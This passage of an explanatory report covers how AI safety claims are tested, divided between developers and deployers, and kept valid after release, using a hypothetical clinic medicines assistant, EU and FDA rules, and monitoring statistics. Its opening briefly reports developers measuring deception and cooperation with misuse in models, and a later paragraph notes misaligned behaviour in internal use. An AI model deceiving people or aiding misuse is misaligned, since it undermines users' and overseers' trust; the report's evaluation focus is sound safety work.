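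Other claims can carry over from one product to another. When Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it measured misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, in Mythos 5. It found a low level, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, and concluded that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model was the same. The inference is reasonable for deception, which the model might attempt in either product. For cooperation with misuse, the risk from Fable is probably lower than the level measured in Mythos, because Fable's safeguards stop some misuse. Neither inference applies to queries that the safeguards pass to another model.

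That exception matters for the clinics. Anthropic says most Claude apps send queries flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5. Companies that build their own products on Fable have to configure this fallback themselves. Anthropic has also reported changing Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, so an innocent question about a medicine could plausibly trigger them.

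If the safeguards flagged 2% of patients' questions, only 312 of the clinics' 15,600 test conversations would involve the fallback model. Even if none of those conversations contained a failure, the clinics could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100 for that model. The clinics should describe the fallback as part of the system and test it separately. They also need to consider patients' privacy, because Fable requires 30 days' data retention by default for safety monitoring.

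#### What a test of the model includes

Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks. One task concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 13 of its 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that it is unclear what result would have crossed the threshold. Like the clinics' test, a threshold for a model needs a pass mark set in advance.

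The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to the product's interface and tools. Although the test was intended to show what the model can do, it measured the model combined with one particular interface and set of tools. The same teams might have done better with better tools, so the result could understate what the model makes possible.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also separates its claims about catastrophic harm from the company's internal use of its models from those about customers' use. For certain kinds of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic considers such harm less likely from customers' use than from internal use. A developer's staff may give a model access to code and computers that no customer could, so internal use needs its own evaluation, even before a public release.

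### Dividing the work

These examples suggest dividing the tests according to who has the necessary access and knowledge.

| Question | Who should answer it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help someone make a weapon? | The developer, with outside experts | The answer matters to every product, and the test needs specialists |
| Do the misuse filters withstand repeated attacks? | Whoever runs the filters | The answer changes with the filters |
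| Does the assistant give safe advice about warfarin? | The deployer | It depends on the leaflets, the medicines list and the patients |
| What happens to a query that the filters flag? | The developer and the deployer | One supplies the filter, and the other configures the fallback |
| Do many products fail in the same way? | The developer or a regulator | No single deployer has the data |

The developer's share of the evidence should cover more than tests of the finished model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise many advanced AI safety cases for arguing that a system is safe to release mainly because testers found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and testing is only one step. On this view, an AI developer should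 also explain, for example, what it did in training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. This argument is weaker for AI because nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its training as well as engineers can predict an engine's from its design. But deployers cannot see the training, so they depend on the developer to document it.

#### Two sets of duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act separates duties for models from duties for their uses. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the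 documentation requirements unless they pose a systemic risk.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules on evaluating each high-risk system's uses apply only from December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission can therefore enforce evaluation of the most powerful models for at least 16 months before the high-risk rules apply, although other laws may cover some high-risk systems in the meantime.

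Raman and colleagues note that a company deploying a general-purpose system may also take on a provider's responsibilities under the Act if it significantly modifies the system. They also argue against relying on computing power alone to decide what to regulate, since an algorithm that allocates organs for transplant may need very little computing power and still determine which patients live. The Act's high-risk rules can cover such an algorithm because they depend on how a system is used.

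#### Master files for medical devices

In the United States, the FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices makes the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product. But manufacturers often cannot inspect the model they build on. The law firm Hall Render (2026) notes that the model may determine what a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output, while the model's developer owns the information about how the model does this.

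The FDA has asked for views on a voluntary "foundation model device master file" to close this gap. The model's developer, or a platform that provides access to it, would send confidential information directly to the FDA. Innolitics lists the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and commitments about updates as possible contents. According to Covington, a manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own application with the developer's permission. MedTech Dive reports that one lawyer compared the idea to the FDA's files on gel capsules, which let a capsule maker show its ingredients to the FDA while keeping them secret from the drug company.

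A capsule is easier to assess in this way because its ingredients stay the same whichever drug it contains. A model's behaviour depends on the system around it, so a file about the model cannot show that a device that uses it is safe. Under the FDA's proposal, submitting a file would not authorise the model for any use, and the manufacturer would still have to demonstrate the device's safety independently (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

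A master file could save every manufacturer from asking the same questions, and reviewers might learn about a weakness that several devices share. But developers might not volunteer the most useful information, and manufacturers might not see it even if they did. The clinics' team would still have to find out for itself that the assistant confuses two medicines with similar names. The FDA has also asked how manufacturers should detect changes to a supplier's model. Such changes could invalidate a claim after release.

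### Fairness without a known context

Harm from unfairness depends almost entirely on context, which limits what a developer can be expected to prevent. Raman and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot be "debiased" once and for all. For example, a model that avoids all racist language might be unable to find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying homes, which would make it useless to researchers who document that discrimination. Raman and colleagues still expect suppliers to fix egregious faults, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive.

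For the rest, Raman and colleagues propose duties to gather and share information rather than requirements for particular results. Suppliers should study how their training decisions affect later products, and disclose who uses their models. Deployers should disclose what their systems are for and how they personalise answers, and find out which social groups their users belong to, with safeguards for privacy. Raman and colleagues also recommend evaluations before and after release, with both real and artificial data, and by both insiders and outsiders. Artificial data can isolate one factor, such as a name, while real data can reveal who is actually disadvantaged.

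This is a sensible division when nobody yet knows which outcomes would be fair. But a company can collect all the required information and still treat people unfairly. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that transparency does not guarantee accountability, and that information about users' identities can expose vulnerable people to surveillance. Once a deployer knows the context, it can also set a limit on outcomes. The clinics could require the upper estimate of the rate of dangerous answers to stay below the same limit in Spanish as in English. The model's developer could not have set that limit, because it didn't know how the clinics' patients would use the answers.

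### Examining AI as if it were a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative AI devices, which combines general and contextual evaluation. According to Eglovitch, the agency describes it as "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". A medical licensing exam cannot cover every patient a doctor will see, so it samples the doctor's knowledge, and supervised practice shows whether the doctor can apply it. The FDA would likewise sample a device's abilities with benchmarks before confirming them clinically.

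Two experts, Patel and Blumenthal, have proposed treating generative AI in clinical care as a new form of intelligence rather than a traditional medical device, and overseeing it for as long as it is in use, as societies do with doctors. According to RAPS, they think the technology should be able to meet the standards that human clinicians meet in training, though physician certification would not be a "literal blueprint".

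The main objection is that a passing exam score doesn't mean the same thing for a machine as it does for a person. An early version of ChatGPT got a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, but Digital Health Insights observes that three years later, clinicians are in no danger of losing their jobs. An expert quoted in Medscape (2026) describes the "fragile frontier" of these models, which can excel at one test and fail abysmally at another.

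A doctor's exam score is informative partly because it is also evidence of skills the exam doesn't test. Someone who knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin has usually also spent years with patients and learned to ask what else they are taking. A model can learn the fact from text without acquiring the habit of asking, so its score is as good evidence of the knowledge as a doctor's score, but much weaker evidence of the habit. The Oxford study of medical advice found a similar gap between models' exam scores and the results of the people who used them.

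A gap in knowledge also has different consequences for a model than for a doctor. Doctors who pass the same exam can often correct one another, but copies of a model cannot, so a pass mark that is acceptable for one doctor may be too low for a model that advises a whole country.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and worry about confusion among regulators. In the United States, the states license doctors.

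The exam objection applies to relying on benchmarks alone, which the FDA does not propose. Human licensing doesn't rely on exams alone either. A licensed doctor still needs a hospital's permission to perform particular procedures there, and a dermatologist with excellent exam results will not get permission to operate on hearts. For the medicines assistant, general tests could serve as the licence, while the clinics would use their own tests, with their patients and their app, to decide what it may do there.

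## Keeping a safety claim valid after release

Suppose the clinics run the remaining 14,300 conversations, find no dangerous answers and release version 2.1 to patients. Their safety claim is well supported on that day, but it applies to one version of the assistant, one mix of patients and the medical advice of the time. All of these can change without anyone at the clinics deciding to change them.

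### How a claim expires

| What changes | Example | Signal | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | A new version runs under the same service name | A notice from the supplier, or new answers to a fixed set of questions | Old and new versions on stored questions, then the full test with fresh ones |
| The clinics change instructions, tools or documents | A new leaflet library | The clinics' own change log | Tests of the changed part, then a sample of whole conversations |
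| Users or inputs drift | Many patients start a newly approved medicine | Weekly counts of languages, ages and medicines | New tests for inputs that are new or much more common; reweighting for the rest |
| Clinical or business practice changes | A guideline reverses its advice, or the pharmacist phone line closes | Guideline updates and management decisions | Regrading of stored answers, or a new study of what patients do next |
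| People use the system outside its stated context | Parents ask about children's doses | A count of excluded requests, including those the assistant answered | Tests of refusal and referral, or a new evaluation if the clinics decide to allow the use |

A supplier's update probably requires the most work of these, because the full test takes pharmacists 865 hours. Stored questions can reveal a bad update with little effort, but the team has seen them so often that passing them can't replace the full test.

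Changes in practice are easy to miss because the system stays the same. If the clinics close the phone line to save money, more patients will act on unchecked answers, and the 17,300 tests may no longer be enough. A "locked" model doesn't change by itself, which removes one reason for a safety claim to expire, but there will still be new users, medicines and guidelines. MedTech Dive reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, nevertheless thinks locked models may not need monitoring after release.

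### Unplanned use and off-label prescribing

Medicine has long dealt with products used outside their tested context. The FDA approves a drug for stated uses, but American doctors may legally prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21% of prescriptions by office-based doctors were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found that off-label prescriptions led to harmful side effects 44% more often than approved uses did. When strong evidence supported the off-label use, however, the rate was about the same as for approved uses, which suggests that the danger comes mainly from the lack of evidence.

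Unplanned use of AI has fewer safeguards than off-label prescribing. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label knows the patient and is responsible for the decision, and the manufacturer generally may not promote that use. A mother who asks the medicines assistant about her child's dose makes the decision alone, and may not know that nobody has tested the assistant for children.

AI has one advantage, because conversations reveal what people use it for, whereas a prescription often omits the reason. Suppose the clinics find that questions about children have risen from 100 to 300 a week. They can build a filter to enforce the exclusion, or evaluate children's medicines as a new context, perhaps starting with a bridging test.

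### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI for drug decisions uses the term "life cycle maintenance" for planned work that keeps a model fit for its context of use as the model or its surroundings change. Sponsors usually need a model's output only once, for example to analyse a trial, and can then stop maintaining it. A model used in manufacturing, however, may inspect vials for years.

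Suppose the manufacturer of Drug B, which uses an AI model to check how full each vial is, switches to a new glassmaker. The new glass reflects light differently, so the old test images are weaker evidence that the model works. Under the guidance, the manufacturer would assess how the change affects the model's performance, taking the model risk into account. It might then have to repeat part of its credibility plan, including retraining and retesting the model. If performance has changed, it should also report the change to the FDA as the regulations require. The FDA wants the maintenance plan to specify the performance measures, how often the manufacturer will check them, and what will trigger a retest.

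The draft also lets sponsors propose in advance how they will manage later changes, including which ones they can make without asking first. The equivalent for medical devices is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Medical Device Network (2025) gives retraining as an example of such a change, and the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* mentions performance targets that the revised algorithm must meet.

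The clinics could write a similar plan. It might allow the team to add leaflets for a new medicine once the assistant has answered 300 questions about it without a dangerous error, which would rule out failure rates above about 1%. It might allow a new version of the model only after the full test. It would not allow the team to add children's medicines, because that would change the context of use.

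Such a plan can't cover an unannounced change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from another law firm, describes the requirements the FDA is considering for changes to a device, including updates to a supplier's model. They range from an entry in the manufacturer's own records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Innolitics, the consultancy, advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed version and notice of changes. In 2024, it asked the FDA whether rerunning a test nightly would be enough to catch an unannounced update.

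A nightly test is a good way to notice that the model has changed, but it often won't show whether the model has become less safe. A run of 300 questions would usually miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. If each run had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team would investigate about 18 of them a year.

### Ways to monitor a released system

The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices describes three monitoring methods. In periodic re-benchmarking, the manufacturer repeats the pre-release tests and compares the results with the original pass marks. This allows a fair comparison over time, but it can't reveal problems with questions patients have only recently begun to ask. In the second method, independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, which include those new questions. The third method is to check for drift in inputs or performance. A program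 can easily count languages and medicines in all 10,000 weekly conversations, so a change in inputs may show up well before graders have found enough failures to prove that the assistant is less safe.

Incident reports can reveal harms that reviewers didn't think to look for, such as those caused by a patient misreading a correct answer. But they are a poor measure of how often harm happens. Someone who bleeds after taking ibuprofen with warfarin may not connect the bleeding with a chat two weeks earlier, and the hospital may never hear about the chat.

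In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) studied reports in the FDA's main database of device problems for about 950 AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The other devices may be safe, or their users may not have noticed or reported the problems, and there is no way to tell which from the reports. Babic and colleagues concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing the safety of AI devices.

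In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association also called for incident reports to cover risks specific to AI. Medical Device Network describes a proposal by researchers in Germany and at Oxford to build mandatory feedback into the interfaces of AI health tools. For the medicines assistant, the app could ask patients the next day what they did and whether anything went wrong. This would be more useful than asking for a rating straight away, because a patient who has just read a wrong answer that sounds confident may well rate it highly.

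### How long it takes to notice a doubling

Suppose a system gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and an update doubles the rate to 2 in 1,000. Reviewers want an 80% chance of noticing (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of conversations they must check is about

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

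where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The answer is about 8,000. In a sample of that size, reviewers would expect 8 dangerous answers at the old rate and 16 at the new one. The formula is slightly optimistic because failures come in whole numbers. An exact calculation gives about 9,100 conversations, with an alarm at 15 or more failures.

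The delay depends on how many conversations reviewers read each week. The table uses the round figure of 8,000 and assumes 10,000 conversations a week and three minutes to review each.

| Conversations reviewed per week | Reviewers' time per week | Time to reach 8,000 | Extra dangerous answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 hours | 160 weeks | 1,600 |
| 200 | 10 hours | 40 weeks | 400 |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 8 weeks | 80 |
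| 4,000 | 200 hours | 2 weeks | 20 |

The clinics' pharmacists review 200 conversations a week. The clinics assume that one dangerous answer in 100 leads to serious harm. At that rate, about four additional patients would suffer serious harm in those 40 weeks, and there would still be a one-in-five chance that the pharmacists had not noticed the change.

The clinics' own limit is much stricter, at one dangerous answer in 5,200 conversations. To notice if that rate doubled, the pharmacists would have to read about 41,800 conversations, which would take four years. By then the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times.

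These delays also assume that the count starts when the rate changes. If the rate doubles halfway through a block of 8,000 conversations, the expected number of failures is 12, and an alarm set at 13 would go off 42% of the time. Reviewers could avoid fixed blocks by using a CUSUM chart, a running total that rises with each failure, falls slightly with each safe answer and never goes below zero. It works no matter when the change begins, but reviewers still have to read thousands of conversations to detect a doubling.

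Larger changes are much easier to catch. If the rate rises tenfold, from 1 to 10 in 1,000, about 300 conversations are enough if two failures trigger an alarm. The pharmacists would read that many in a week and a half.

They could also focus on the riskiest conversations. Suppose a program flags the riskiest 5%, such as those that mention warfarin or a double dose, and these contain 80% of the dangerous answers. The rate among flagged conversations is then 16 in 1,000, and reviewers need to read only about 490 of them to notice a doubling. At 200 a week, this takes two and a half weeks instead of 40. But reviewers who read only flagged conversations would miss any new kind of error that the program doesn't flag. If they read 150 flagged and 50 random conversations each week, they would still notice the doubling in just over three weeks.

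### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

In the 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about the benefits and risks of a generative AI device in return for stronger monitoring after release. The FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* already covers such uncertainty in several kinds of device decision, but not in the 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to one already on the market. More than 96% of AI devices are cleared through that route, according to the American Hospital Association, as reported by the trade magazine 24x7. The device specialist Lenz says that, in practice, the FDA has been reluctant to accept more uncertainty before release in return for monitoring afterward.

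Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. A study done months before launch tests one frozen version on one group of people, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything. Monitoring covers the product patients use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its point about frozen versions is sound.

In its 2025 comments to the FDA, the American Hospital Association suggested that detailed monitoring plans, with additional controls where appropriate, could streamline clearance. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for controls after release to be proportionate to risk. It also asked for examples of when shadow deployment, which exposes no patient to the output, would provide reliable enough evidence.

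Accepting less testing before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward works only if somebody does the monitoring, and comments on an earlier FDA request in 2025 suggest that few groups want to do it. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, an industry group, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new monitoring requirements and preferred to rely on existing quality rules. The American Hospital Association and the American College of Surgeons wanted manufacturers to be responsible, and the hospital association warned that rural facilities may lack the staff. Vaidya reported that provider groups took a similar position on generative AI devices in 2026. If manufacturers won reduced testing and also kept monitoring requirements light, patients would be less protected both before and after release.

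Patients who commented in 2025 emphasised what happens before anyone detects a fault. Andrea Downing, of the patient group the Light Collective, wrote that patients experience an AI error as extra visits and tests, confusion or distress, which the usual measures rarely capture. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic condition, wanted patients to know when AI is involved in their care and when the model changes. Neither was answering the 2026 question, but both describe burdens that a manufacturer's savings would not offset for the patient.

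Recalls also give some reason for caution. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an eye on clinical validation gaps in AI-enabled medical devices* (2025) cites a *JAMA Health Forum* study that linked 60 of about 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mostly affected devices without clinical validation. This doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, and some recalls show that monitoring worked, but patients were already using the devices when the problems were found.

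The clinics can estimate how much the trade would harm their own patients. Suppose they had released the assistant after the first 3,000 tests, which supported a rate below 1 in 900, and relied on reviewing a random 200 conversations a week. If the true rate was 1 in 900, the pharmacists would need to read about 3,850 conversations, or 19 weeks' worth, to have an 80% chance of noticing that it exceeded 1 in 5,200. By then patients would have received about 214 dangerous answers, and about two patients would have been seriously harmed. In return, the clinics would have saved the 715 hours that the remaining tests required.

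A small release changes this calculation. If the clinics began with 500 conversations a week and pharmacists read all of them, the pharmacists would have read 3,850 conversations in under eight weeks. Patients would receive about four dangerous answers in that time, and the chance that anyone came to serious harm would be about 4%. Pharmacists who read the answers within minutes could phone some of those patients before they acted on the advice. On these numbers, it is reasonable to accept more uncertainty at release if there are few conversations and pharmacists read nearly all of them, but not if there are 10,000 a week and reviewers read 2%.

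The first patients would still face a higher risk per conversation than later ones, so the clinics should tell them so. According to the National Law Review, an earlier FDA draft on uncertainty said a device's label might have to explain what data were being collected and why. If the data cast doubt on the device's safety, the agency could convene an advisory committee and then decide what to do. A simpler rule for the clinics would be to suspend the assistant after the third dangerous answer in the first 3,850 conversations. An assistant that just met the limit of 1 dangerous answer in 5,200 conversations would have about a 4% chance of being suspended by mistake.
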